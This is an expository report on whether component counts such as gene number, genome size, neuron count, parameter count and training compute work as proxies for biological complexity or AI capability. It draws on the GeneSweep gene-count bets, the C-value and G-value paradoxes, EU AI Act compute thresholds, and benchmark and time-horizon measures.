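# Component counts as proxies for complexity in biology and AI

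## What is counted and what the count is meant to show

A component count is a tally of the parts in an organism or a machine, such as the genes in a genome, the neurons in a brain or the parameters in an AI model. Biologists and AI researchers use these counts as proxies for things that are harder to measure. Gene count is a proxy for an organism's complexity, and neuron count for an animal's cleverness. The usual proxies for an AI model's capability are its parameter count and the amount of computation used to train it.

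Component counts have a mixed record as proxies for complexity. Humans turned out to have about as many protein-coding genes as a millimetre-long worm, far fewer than many geneticists had expected. AI developers, however, plan very expensive training runs around scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computation. Whether the gene count result is a warning for AI depends on what people count in each field and what they use the count for.

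### The parts

DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, and an organism's genome is its full set of DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes carry the instructions for a protein. According to *Gene*, an entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), scientists have long debated the definition, and a wider version includes stretches of DNA that produce a working molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Gene counts usually include only protein-coding genes, of which humans have about 20,000.

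Two numbers describe the size of a genome. *The g-value paradox* (Hahn and Wray, 2002) defines the C-value as the amount of DNA in one set of an organism's chromosomes. The C refers to constancy, since members of one species all have about the same amount. The G-value is the number of genes. Chemists could estimate the C-value from the mass of DNA in a cell long before anyone could sequence a genome. Finding the G-value requires the genome's sequence, which software can search for stretches with the right start and stop signals. The resulting count usually includes both known and predicted genes. It also ignores alternative splicing, in which a cell makes several products from one gene by cutting and joining its messenger copies in different ways, so a gene with ten products still counts only once.

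A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on, mostly as electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, and a single neuron can have thousands. Anatomists estimate the number of neurons by counting them in thin, stained slices of brain, or by dissolving the tissue into a uniform liquid and counting cell nuclei in a few drops, and then scaling up. Synapses are harder to count because they are small enough to need an electron microscope, so a figure for a whole brain is generally scaled up from tiny samples.

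A parameter is a number inside an AI model that training adjusts. A language model in training repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. Parameters are the easiest components in this report to count, because designers choose how many a model will have before training starts.

Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, so it measures speed rather than amount. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference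 compute is the number the model uses each time it answers or acts.

Nobody watches the operations go by one at a time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, by their peak speed, and by the share of that peak they reached. So 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation come to about 10²³ FLOP. Or they can work from the model itself. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the approximation is

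C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 is simple bookkeeping. Each parameter costs about two operations per token while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the computer works out how to adjust it.

Two of the Commission's worked examples show that parameter count and training compute can rank models in opposite orders. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10²³. The first model has six times the parameters but a little over half the training compute, so which model is bigger depends on the measure used. What either model can do is a separate question.

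People have to decide what to include in a compute count, much as they do with genes. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best ten. Under the Commission's guidelines, if those texts are not public, the computation used to generate all 100 counts toward the cumulative total. The computation that trained an older "parent" model, from whose outputs the new one learns, need not count. Both conventions are defensible. Once people agree on the conventions, two people counting the same thing should get roughly the same number, but no one can promise that for complexity or intelligence.

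### What complexity might mean

Valentine, in *The Evolution of Genomic and Morphological Complexity in Metazoans*, starts from the idea that a thing is complex if a full description of it has to be long. A thorough description of an animal's body would have to begin with subatomic particles, so he instead uses an index that is at least somewhat sensitive to complexity, the number of distinct cell types in a species, such as muscle cells or skin cells. In *Early metazoan evolution and the concept of progress* (online 2017), Valentine puts the range for living animals at 4 in placozoans, which are tiny flat sea creatures, to over 210 in higher mammals. These figures use what he calls a lumper's definition, which groups similar cells together generously, and a definition that split them more finely would give different counts.

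Other biologists have counted body parts, such as the different kinds of leg on a crustacean or one of its relatives, or measured how much a backboned animal's vertebrae differ along the spine. Researchers who study animal minds look at behaviour instead, such as whether a bird can solve an unfamiliar puzzle or how long it remembers where it hid food. Behaviour is closer to what people mean by "clever", but a test that works for a crow may be unsuitable for an octopus.

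The biologist Daniel McShea spent much of the 1990s asking whether any of this could support the familiar view that life has grown more complex, from simple cells to human beings. In *Complexity and evolution*, McShea (1991) observed that evolutionists had agreed for at least a century that complexity increases, on almost no evidence, and suggested that cultural or perceptual bias might partly explain why the agreement had lasted. He told a university reporter, "Nobody knows how to define complexity, much less measure it" (Pobojewski, *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*).

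In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996), McShea proposes defining complexity narrowly, as the number of different types of parts or interactions in a system. He separates parts from interactions because a heart has one main job, while a liver takes part in many processes. Either can be arranged in nested levels, as cells sit inside organs and organs inside bodies, or all on one level. This gives four types of complexity, which are logically independent. A trilobite, an extinct sea creature with a segmented shell, might have fewer kinds of parts than a human but more interactions among them. McShea compares asking which is more complex overall to asking whether a balloon is larger than a cannonball, which depends on whether one means volume or mass. The types might still be correlated in practice, as volume and mass often are, but someone would have to show that.

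McShea accepts the objection that his definition makes a wrecked car as complex as a working one, since both have the same number of kinds of parts. Leaving function out of the definition lets researchers test whether complex things function better instead of assuming it. The same reasoning applies to assuming that humans are the most complex. A scientist who bases the criteria for complexity on what highly capable systems, including humans, have in common will end up with a scale that puts humans at or near the top. If the scientist fixes the criteria beforehand, humans might not stand out. They might also rank highest merely because specialists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, far more closely than other animals and so have probably found more of their cell types.

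Hahn and Wray saw "assumptions and chauvinism" in the expectation that humans should have many more genes than a fly, though they also found it hard to give up the intuition that complexity rises from yeast to worms to flies to humans. That intuition is not a measurement, so a gene count that doesn't match it does not necessarily miss a real difference between the organisms.

To test a proxy, in machines as in animals, one needs a separate measure of what it stands for. If complexity means the information in an organism's DNA, one can't test whether DNA predicts complexity, because the two are the same thing. McShea uses mayonnaise to show that a complicated recipe can produce a smooth, uniform substance.

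### What capability might mean

AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can test their subjects with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A model's capability is then, roughly, its score. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, using cases where several models took the same benchmark.

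Another approach measures capability by the tasks a model completes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives human experts and AI agents the same self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long the humans take, then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon". This number describes the difficulty of a particular kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in two hours.

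These numbers raise a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't check a personality test by observing personality directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that a ruler measures length, whereas a reasoning benchmark measures answers to some questions, from which people infer something called reasoning. Yet people often treat benchmark scores as summaries of ability, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out, and the scores affect which models they adopt.

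Time horizons have a similar problem. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) drops that assumption and recommends reading the horizons alongside plots that check whether human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI. METR also warns that, as of May 2026, its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. The scores still have value, but when one disagrees with a parameter count, the score may be the one that is wrong.

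### Predictor, bound and cause

People who say that a count "matters" can mean at least three things. They may mean that it is a predictor, which correlates with the outcome across cases, or a bound, which limits what a system can hold or do. Or they may mean that it is a cause, so that raising the count with all else fixed raises the outcome.

Suppose all we know about a town's library is how many shelves it has. Across a hundred towns, the number of shelves might predict the quality of the collection fairly well, because rich towns tend to build large libraries and buy good books. This can work even if the shelves do nothing to improve the collection. The prediction fails for a different kind of town, such as one that builds a grand reading hall to impress visitors and leaves its shelves half empty.

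A component count can set an upper limit on capacity without a survey. A library with 100 shelves that each hold 30 books cannot shelve more than 3,000. The count gives only a maximum, since the shelves may be mostly empty, and it is very weak evidence of whether the books are worth reading. An AI model with a billion 16-bit parameters likewise cannot store more than 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes, in them, however its developers train it.

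To test whether the number of shelves affects how many books readers can find, someone has to add shelves to a library without changing its budget or staff. If books were piling up in the basement for lack of space, readers will find more of them. If the old shelves were half empty, the new ones will make no difference. A bound is therefore a cause when the system has reached it, so the same count can be a cause in one library and have no effect in another.

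This is why a count's success in one role is such weak evidence that it will succeed in another. The number of shelves can predict library quality across towns even if adding shelves improves no library, because wealthier towns have both more shelves and better libraries. Conversely, adding shelves might improve every crowded library, but the towns with the most shelves might be old industrial ones that stopped buying books decades ago. A survey would then find no correlation, or a negative one, and anybody who concluded that shelves don't matter would be wrong about the crowded libraries. Exceptions also matter differently in each role. A single library with 4,000 books on those 100 shelves would refute the bound, whereas a predictor can be useful despite many exceptions.

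European law uses training compute to predict a model's capabilities but allows for exceptions. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models. The guidelines give the example of a system trained with ten times that much compute purely to transcribe speech, which isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and keeps it partly because it combines model size and quantity of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

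The transcription system is also an example of what goes wrong when component counts are compared across designs. When systems share a design, the count is nearly the only difference between them, so any effect it has will show. When their designs differ, many other things vary too. Worse, the components being counted may no longer be equivalent. One gene may have a single product and another a dozen. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while other models use all of them.

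A count that predicts outcomes well within one design has passed the easier test. Developers compare similar systems when they train a family of models on the same recipe and change only the size, as do biologists when they compare closely related species. But the comparisons people care about most, such as a human with a worm or a brain with a computer, are between designs that share very little, so the count has to predict the outcome despite all the other differences.

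## The human gene count and the forecasts that missed it

While the Human Genome Project was still sequencing human DNA, geneticists disagreed widely about how many genes it would find, and some of them bet on the number. Their betting pool, GeneSweep, ran from 2000 to 2003. According to Ledbetter and Utz's *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, a history for NHGRI, the British bioinformatician Ewan Birney started it at a bar in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, New York, during a genome conference in May 2000. He went round with a notebook, asking people to bet a dollar on a gene count.

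Birney also had to decide what counted as a gene, and he added a footnote to the rules each time someone raised an awkward case. Only protein-coding genes counted. According to *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* in Genome Biology, the organisers left out genes that produce only RNA because they expected those to be too difficult to assess in time.

More than 460 people bet on the number of human genes, with guesses from roughly 20,000 to over 200,000. In 2003 Birney announced an estimated total of 24,847. Lee Rowen, who sequenced DNA at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle, won half of the $1,200 prize with the closest bet, 25,947. Researchers have since lowered the total to about 20,000, so even the winning bet was about 30% too high.

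The typical bet was much further off. By July 2000 Birney had collected 228 bets, and the Los Angeles Times' *$1 Gets You Into This Gene Pool* gave their median as 53,700. Birney had bet a little under 50,000.

### Why the guesses were so high

Birney later summed up the reasoning behind the forecasts as "We've got to have more than a worm!" Geneticists already knew that *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with only about a thousand cells, had about 20,000 protein-coding genes. People assumed that humans must have more because they are obviously more complex.

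The fruit fly already gave reason to doubt this argument. It has a more elaborate body than the worm, yet its count was 13,601 genes, some 5,000 fewer. The Los Angeles Times printed both numbers in its report on the betting and quoted Birney as saying that organisms don't become complex "just by having more genes", although he had bet on a human count more than twice the worm's.

Many geneticists had also grown used to a much larger figure. The official plan for the Human Genome Project put the number at 100,000 in 1990, and *Between a chicken and a grape* (Pertea and Salzberg, 2010) suggests that this came from a very rough calculation. The genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical units of DNA. If a typical gene is 30,000 bases long and genes fill the whole genome, there is room for 100,000 genes. But most of the genome lies outside genes or in stretches that code for no protein.

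The geneticist Friedrich Vogel had made a similar assumption in 1964, with a more extreme result. He took the two protein chains of haemoglobin as typical, which implied genes of about 450 bases, and divided the genome by that length to get 6.7 million genes. He found the number "disturbingly high". The accuracy of such estimates depends on the guess about how much of the genome each gene takes up.

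The figure of 100,000 lasted much longer than Vogel's. In 1992 Bernadine Healy, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, told Congress that the human genome was estimated to contain "well over 100,000 genes". Incyte and Human Genome Sciences also had a commercial reason to favour high numbers. They sold access to private gene databases, and a database that seemed to hold over 100,000 genes was more attractive to customers (HUM-MOLGEN, 2000).

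### Three estimates published in one month

In June 2000, *Nature Genetics* published three data-based estimates of the human gene count, and the highest was more than three times the lowest.

The high forecast came from expressed sequence tags. When a cell uses a gene, it first makes an RNA copy, and a tag is a short stretch of sequence read from that copy. Researchers can collect millions of tags, join the ones that overlap and count the distinct sequences. Liang, Holt and colleagues (2000) did this with tags from many tissues in *Gene Index analysis of the human genome estimates approximately 120,000 genes*. John Quackenbush, a member of the team, bet on 118,253 genes, though he told the Los Angeles Times that his number was "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong".

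This method can overcount genes because two tags from opposite ends of one gene may not overlap, and so look like two genes. Stray copies of DNA that isn't a gene also add to the total. Steven Salzberg, another member of the team, later presented corrected figures. According to Salzberg (2007), the total fell to 81,000 once the team stopped overcounting tags from antibody genes, and to 57,000 when they extrapolated from chromosomes 21 and 22, whose sequences were already available.

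Brent Ewing and Philip Green of the University of Washington also used tags but estimated only 35,000 genes. They too used chromosomes 21 and 22 as a check. Researchers can measure how far a raw tally of tags overstates the number of genes on a chromosome whose genes are fairly well known, then correct the tally for the rest of the genome. The gap between 35,000 and 120,000 therefore came largely from how each team converted tag counts into gene counts.

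Hugues Roest Crollius and his colleagues at Genoscope, a French sequencing centre, compared human DNA with that of a pufferfish. Coding DNA tends to evolve more slowly than other DNA, according to Genoscope's *Questions about Exofish*, so stretches that still match between such distant relatives are probably parts of genes. One gene can contain several matching stretches, so the team worked out the average number per gene from two sets of human genes whose sequences they already had.

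Roest Crollius recalled in 2024 that there were about 100,000 matches, and that the two sets gave 2.58 and 3.18 matches per gene. Dividing 100,000 by those numbers gives about 39,000 and 31,000 genes. The team's published range was lower, 28,000 to 34,000, though he remembered its lower end as about 27,000. The most likely explanation is that he rounded up the number of matches. A count of 88,000 would give 34,100 and 27,700 genes, almost exactly the published range.

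None of these methods assumed anything about how complex humans are. Quackenbush's high figure came from a measurement error, so the worm argument doesn't fully explain the high bets. But it may have affected which measurements people believed. When Roest Crollius presented the pufferfish result at the conference where the betting began, Birney, who was in the room, thought, "This guy's mad!" Roest Crollius remembered the audience as "a bit shaken".

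The people who shared the prize reached their low numbers in different ways. Rowen had helped sequence a gene about 1.8 million bases long, and she began to look for other large ones. She concluded that the average gene was bigger than people thought, which left room for fewer of them. According to the Turkish magazine Bilim ve Teknik (2003), she placed her bet in 2001, the year the first draft counts appeared, so she had more information than the first bettors. Olivier Jaillon, who bet on 26,500, worked at Genoscope.

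The third winner, Paul Dear of the UK's Medical Research Council, bet on 27,462 and did better than nearly all the experts, though his argument was no more rigorous than theirs. *A Short Exploration of How Scientists' Guess* reproduces his explanation to the New York Times. He said he had been drinking in a bar late at night, when people's behaviour didn't seem very different from that of fruit flies, so twice the fly's gene count seemed ample. He took the exact number from his date of birth, 27 April 1962.

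### The count since 2001

Two teams published drafts of the human genome in February 2001. The public project estimated 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes. Its commercial rival, Celera, reported 26,588 with strong evidence and about 12,000 weaker candidates. In 2004 the public project lowered its range to between 20,000 and 25,000.

When Birney named the GeneSweep winner in 2003, the gene count was still changing. Science (2003) reported that researchers had settled on a figure so that the contest could end, and that 3,000 of the genes counted might be pseudogenes, broken copies that no longer work. Different programs also found different numbers of genes in the same genome. The official GeneSweep program, which looked for sequences similar to known genes and proteins, found about 24,500. Another leading program, GENSCAN, looked for patterns typical of genes and predicted 45,000. If the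 organisers had chosen GENSCAN, Rowen would have lost to someone who had bet on a number near 45,000.

The catalogues now agree much more closely. *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint list of 19,062 protein-coding genes for which two leading catalogues match completely on at least one version of the gene's product. One of the two, GENCODE (2026), lists 19,442 protein-coding genes in its fiftieth release, published in June, so the median bet of July 2000 was nearly three times too high.

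The same release also lists about 43,500 genes that produce only RNA. Counting them would bring the human total to about 63,000 and make many of the losing bets fairly accurate, but only by luck, since most bettors were not thinking of RNA genes. The RNA total is also far less certain than the protein-coding count. Amaral and colleagues found that catalogues of long RNA genes, the largest group, ranged from under 18,000 entries to over 96,000, and most of these genes have no known function.

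### Who was surprised

The biochemist Laurence Moran has for years used his blog, Sandwalk, to dispute the claim, often made in accounts of the genome project, that the low gene count astonished everyone. In *Facts and Myths Concerning the Historical Estimates of the Number of Genes* (2007), he argues that well-informed scientists had long expected about 30,000 genes. In his view, the people who were surprised had ignored the evidence because they wanted humans to have far more genes than "lower" species.

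Moran's oldest evidence is an argument from harmful mutations. He quotes a 1972 passage by the geneticist Susumu Ohno, who noted that a given gene has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of acquiring a harmful mutation in each generation. With 100,000 genes, that would mean about one new harmful mutation per generation, which Ohno thought a species could not bear. Other geneticists, allowing for mutations that do harm only when a person inherits two copies, had put the number of genes at about 30,000. This argument gives only an upper bound, and the true number turned out to be well below it.

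By 1980 researchers had also estimated in the laboratory that mouse embryos use about 20,000 genes, by measuring how much of the DNA matched RNA in the cells. Moran says the general view then was that mammals had at most 30,000 genes. At about the same time, the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert popularized the rival figure of 100,000. According to Moran, Gilbert's calculation rested on no experimental evidence.

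Moran is right that low estimates existed before the draft genome. Ohno's passage was published nearly thirty years earlier, and two of the three estimates in *Nature Genetics* were close to 30,000. Writers who say that all forecasts before the draft were 50,000 or more are wrong.

Moran's account of who was surprised is harder to accept. Healy's testimony and the project's official plan show that leading institutions backed the high figure. By 2000 the prevailing estimate had fallen, but not to 30,000. Gerald Rubin, who led the public effort to sequence the fruit fly genome, told the Los Angeles Times that he would probably bet on about 55,000, "which is what most scientists think". Half of the 228 bets were above 53,700, and Progress Educational Trust counted Rowen among "only a handful" of entrants who bet below 30,000. Moran cites the many bets between 40,000 and 50,000 as a sign that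 experts expected a low number, but a bet of 45,000 was still more than twice the actual count.

Many of the people betting at Cold Spring Harbor were themselves sequencing the genome or writing the software to find its genes. They may have guessed too high because the case for a low number came mostly from older work on mutation rates and RNA, which a genome sequencer in 2000 might never have needed to read. In Sandwalk's *Deflated egos and the G-value paradox* (2018), Moran instead blames the belief that humans must be genetically more complex than other animals. That fits Birney's explanation of the worm argument, but it doesn't explain Quackenbush's tags.

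### From complexity to a count

Bettors who relied on the worm argument took human complexity for granted and inferred the number of genes from it. People who judge an AI model by its parameter count, or forecast when AI will match the brain, do the reverse and infer capability from a count. Both inferences require complexity or capability to rise with the count, so the failure of one is some evidence against the other.

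How strongly the missed forecasts count against a link between gene number and complexity depends on why they were wrong. If a bettor overestimated because of faulty tag counts, the error isn't evidence either way. The near match between the human and worm gene counts is more informative, but it compares only two species, and there could still be a weak correlation across many species.

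## Genome size, gene number and complexity across species

Biologists first looked for a link between genomes and complexity by measuring the total amount of DNA in many species, and the results puzzled them for decades.

### The C-value paradox

When researchers first reported in 1948 that the C-value, or genome size, is constant within a species, they took this as a sign that genes consist of DNA. Surveys of animals in the early 1950s showed that more complex organisms do not always have more DNA. A typical salamander, for example, has 5 to 15 times as much DNA as a typical bird or mammal. This was puzzling because complex organisms presumably needed more genes, and so should have had more DNA. Biologists later named the mismatch between genome size and complexity the C-value paradox.

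The human genome has about 3.2 billion bases. An onion's has about 16 billion, and that of the marbled lungfish, an African freshwater fish, has 129.9 billion according to a 1971 measurement. The current record belongs to *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a fork fern from New Caledonia. In *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*, Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024) measured its genome at 160.45 billion bases, about 50 times the human figure. They stained the fern's cell nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA and compared their brightness with that of nuclei from plants of known genome size. Guinness World Records' *Largest genome* lists it as the largest by "best-practice methods". The smallest known genome among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, belongs to a microscopic parasite and has 2.6 million bases.

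The figure of 670 billion bases for an amoeba, often cited in textbooks and on websites as the largest genome, is no longer valid. Barzilay, Alcino and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating evidence for giant genomes in amoebae*, trace the giant sizes to a single set of measurements from the 1960s, based on the weight of DNA in amoeba cultures. *Amoeba dubia* measured 0.7 billionths of a gram per cell, which converts to about 685 billion bases. Much of that DNA probably came from other organisms, because amoebae eat microbes and often have bacteria living inside them, and no filter removes all of these. An amoeba's nucleus can also hold many copies of its genome.

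Fully sequenced amoebae from the same broad group as *Amoeba proteus*, the best-known species, have genomes of 14.4 to 52.4 million bases. Barzilay and colleagues put the *Amoeba proteus* genome at 24.5 to 28.1 million bases, but this estimate is weak. Nobody had sequenced the whole genome, so they estimated the number of genes and assumed that genome size follows gene number, as it does in 15 sequenced relatives. This method would miss a large amount of non-coding DNA. Other researchers have measured DNA equivalent to 14 to 42 billion bases in a single nucleus of the species, but this may include many copies of the genome. The genome's size is still uncertain, but there is no good evidence that it reaches hundreds of billions of bases.

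The discovery of non-coding DNA in the early 1970s resolved the original paradox. Protein-coding sequence makes up only about 1.5% of the human genome. Nearly half consists of transposable elements (stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome) and the remains of elements that no longer can. Genomes can therefore grow enormously without gaining genes. Cultivated rice has 390 million bases and a wild relative has 965 million, a difference that *The C-Fern (Ceratopteris richardii) genome* attributes to transposable elements.

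A genome can also be large because an ancestor's whole set of chromosomes doubled. *The relationship between non-protein-coding DNA and eukaryotic complexity* (2007) suggests that differences in the number of chromosome sets may largely explain the C-value paradox. The largest known genomes make that doubtful. The fork fern probably has eight sets per cell, four from each parent, so its reproductive cells would have four. Those cells contain 160 billion bases, or about 40 billion per set, which is still over 12 times the size of the human genome. Fernández and colleagues know of no whole-genome duplications behind the largest lungfish and salamander genomes.

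### The onion test

Knowing that most DNA is non-coding doesn't tell us what that DNA does. In 2007 the biologist T. Ryan Gregory proposed that anyone who thinks they have found a function for all of it should explain why an onion needs about five times as much DNA for that function as a human does. Genome size also varies widely among the onion's close relatives, which makes it difficult to explain the gap by saying that onions are unusual. Species in the onion genus, *Allium*, range from about 7 billion to 31 billion bases, and it's hard to see why one of them would need more than four times as much gene regulation as another.

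The onion test counts only against the idea that non-coding DNA as a whole has a function that requires more of it in more complex organisms. It is compatible with the claim that a tenth of human non-coding DNA regulates genes, because the other nine tenths can vary freely. The amount of DNA may also have effects that don't depend on its sequence. For instance, species with more DNA tend to have larger cells that divide more slowly. Experiments are a better way to find out what a particular stretch of DNA does, and a later section covers them.

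The same reasoning is a problem for using the proportion of non-coding DNA as a measure of complexity. *The relationship between non-protein-coding DNA and eukaryotic complexity* (2007) reports that this proportion rises consistently with complexity in sequenced genomes, but nobody had sequenced a lungfish or a salamander at the time. If a lungfish has about as much coding DNA as a human, roughly 48 million bases, its genome would be more than 99.9% non-coding, compared with 98.5% for the human genome. The lungfish would then rank as more complex than the human.

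### From DNA to genes to information

Complexity might still follow the number of genes if the extra DNA was mostly non-coding. Hahn and Wray tested this in 2002 on five species with sequenced genomes and found that it did not, a mismatch they called the G-value paradox.

| Species | DNA (millions of bases) | Estimated genes |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 12 | 6,000 |
| Fruit fly | 120 | 14,000 |
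| *C. elegans* (worm) | 97 | 19,000 |
| Thale cress (a small weed) | 125 | 26,000 |
| Human | 2,900 | 31,000 |

In Hahn and Wray's table, humans had about 24 times as much DNA as a fruit fly but only a little over twice as many genes. They predicted that within a few years some "lowly organism", probably a plant, would turn out to have more genes than humans. Thale cress, a plant already in their table, has well over the roughly 20,000 genes now counted in humans.

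They also listed reasons why a gene count might be a poor measure of what a genome encodes. Some would raise the human total. A gene can act at several times and places in the body, a protein can have several functions, and cells can chemically modify proteins after making them. Alternative splicing was the easiest to quantify. Humans were estimated at the time to have about 69,000 distinct proteins and the worm at most 25,000, a ratio of 2.8 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 for genes. Another correction would lower the worm's total, since about 40% of its genes had arisen by duplication and some might be redundant.

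Hahn and Wray used "I-value" for the information in a genome after all such corrections. When the amount of DNA failed to match complexity, biologists turned to the number of genes, and when that failed too, they could turn to information. But the I-value has no formula, so nobody can calculate or test it.

The paper that proposed the I-value also raised doubts that it would work. It suggested that a genome might be like a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way. Some gut bacteria use three enzymes to make the amino acid proline, while fungi and higher plants use two and *Clostridia* bacteria use one. They all make the same product, so we can infer little about it from the number of genes involved. The worm's development is similarly wasteful, producing 131 cells that then die, about an eighth of all the cells it makes. If evolution often leaves organisms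 with needlessly long genetic instructions, even a perfect measure of genomic information could fail to predict complexity, and the mismatch between gene number and complexity would not be a paradox.

### Why counting pairs does not help

One of Hahn and Wray's arguments was that a small difference in gene number could matter a great deal, because proteins work in combination. With *n* genes that each make one protein, the number of possible pairs is

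n(n − 1) / 2

Each of *n* proteins can pair with *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs when each is counted once. For 31,000 human genes this gives 480 million pairs, and another 100 genes would add 3.1 million. Hahn and Wray reported 162 million pairs for the worm, which corresponds to 18,000 genes, but their table lists 19,000, which would give 180 million. Humans had at least 2.6 times as many possible pairs as the worm on either figure, with only about 1.6 times as many genes.

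With current gene counts, humans no longer have more possible gene pairs than worms. Both have about 20,000 genes, which gives about 200 million possible pairs. Thale cress, with 26,000 genes, has 338 million.

More accurate gene counts wouldn't fix the argument, because the formula depends only on *n*. It can widen a gap between two species, but it can't separate species with equal gene counts or rank a species with fewer genes higher. The same is true of formulas for groups of three or ten proteins.

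The formula also counts every pair of proteins that could interact, although most pairs in a cell never do. A count of actual interactions would be more relevant. Schad, Tompa and Hegyi (2011), in *The relationship between proteome size, structural disorder and organism complexity*, used a database of known interactions for 16 species and found no correlation between the number of interactions and the number of cell types. They thought the most likely reason was that the database still lacked too many interactions, so the idea remains largely untested.

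### Predicting the number of cell types

Most researchers looking for a better genomic predictor of complexity have measured it by the number of cell types. Schad and colleagues compared this number with total protein length in 76 organisms, from bacteria to humans, counting only the longest protein from each gene. Among the eukaryotes, total protein length accounted for 13% of the variation in the number of cell types when they included plants and 63% when they left plants out. Gene number was a worse predictor, with a weak but significant correlation only when they treated plants separately.

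Leaving plants out is reasonable for predicting the number of cell types in animals and fungi, but much less so for claiming that more genes bring more complexity, because plants are the main counterexample. They have many genes for their number of cell types, perhaps because whole-genome duplication is common among flowering plants and leaves them with spare gene copies.

In *Correcting for Differential Transcript Coverage Reveals a Strong Relationship between Alternative Splicing*, Chen, Bush and colleagues (2014) compared a longer list of predictors, focusing mainly on alternative splicing. Splicing is hard to compare fairly because researchers find more of it in species they have studied more. To correct for this, the team used the same amount of data for every gene. They drew ten RNA sequences at random from those available for a gene, counted the splicing differences, repeated this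 100 times and took the average.

Data on every predictor were available for 24 species. The table gives r², the share of variation in cell type number that each predictor accounts for.

| Predictor | r² | r² corrected for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing events per gene | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Share of genes with alternative splicing | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Interaction sites (domains) per protein | 0.59 | 0.59 |
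| Total protein length, all versions | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Total protein length, one version per gene | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Number of genes | −0.01 | 0.26 |

The value for gene number is slightly negative, which can happen when r² is adjusted for sample size, and is effectively zero. The right-hand column corrects for the resemblance between related species. A mouse and a rat, for example, share most of their features because they share recent ancestors, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence. The value for gene number rises to 0.26 with this correction, and to 0.34 in an uncorrected analysis of animals and fungi alone.

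Gene number seems to be weakly linked to complexity across species, at least in some analyses. It's less clear whether gene number and splicing together predict complexity better than splicing alone. In their main analysis, Chen and colleagues found no significant link between gene number and cell type number after controlling for splicing. They did find one when they first corrected for how heavily scientists had sequenced each species.

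Heavily sequenced species tended to have both more recorded splicing and more recorded cell types. Removing the effect of sequencing effort therefore also weakened the result for splicing, cutting the r² for splicing events from 0.83 to 0.47 in a larger group of species. Some of the original fit may reflect scientists' interest in humans and their relatives. Chimpanzees, for example, have fewer recorded cell types than humans, which Chen and colleagues attribute to humans being better studied. But if vertebrates really are more complex as well as more heavily studied, the adjustment also removes some of the real difference.

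Yang, Wang and Kang (2021), in *Alternative splicing level related to intron size and organism complexity*, retested the link between splicing and cell type number with newer data from 37 animal species, to rule out an effect of introns, the stretches that a cell cuts out of a gene's RNA copy. In a set of 14 species with long introns, splicing rose with cell type number. In a second set, with shorter introns, the correlation was significant only after they dropped three species with few cell types but a lot of splicing. Pooling all the species gave a fairly strong positive correlation, so the link is probably real, but less regular than an r² of 0.87 suggests.

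The cell type numbers are coarse. Yang and colleagues assigned all 12 of their flies and related insects the same number, 59, and gave seven other species 119 each. When species share a number, a sample contains fewer independent measurements of complexity than it has species.

### Splicing and genetic drift

If species with more cell types do have more alternative splicing, most of the extra splicing may be error, as Bénitière, Necsulea and Duret (2024) argue in *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy*. Another explanation is that splicing gives these species extra proteins, which allow extra kinds of cell.

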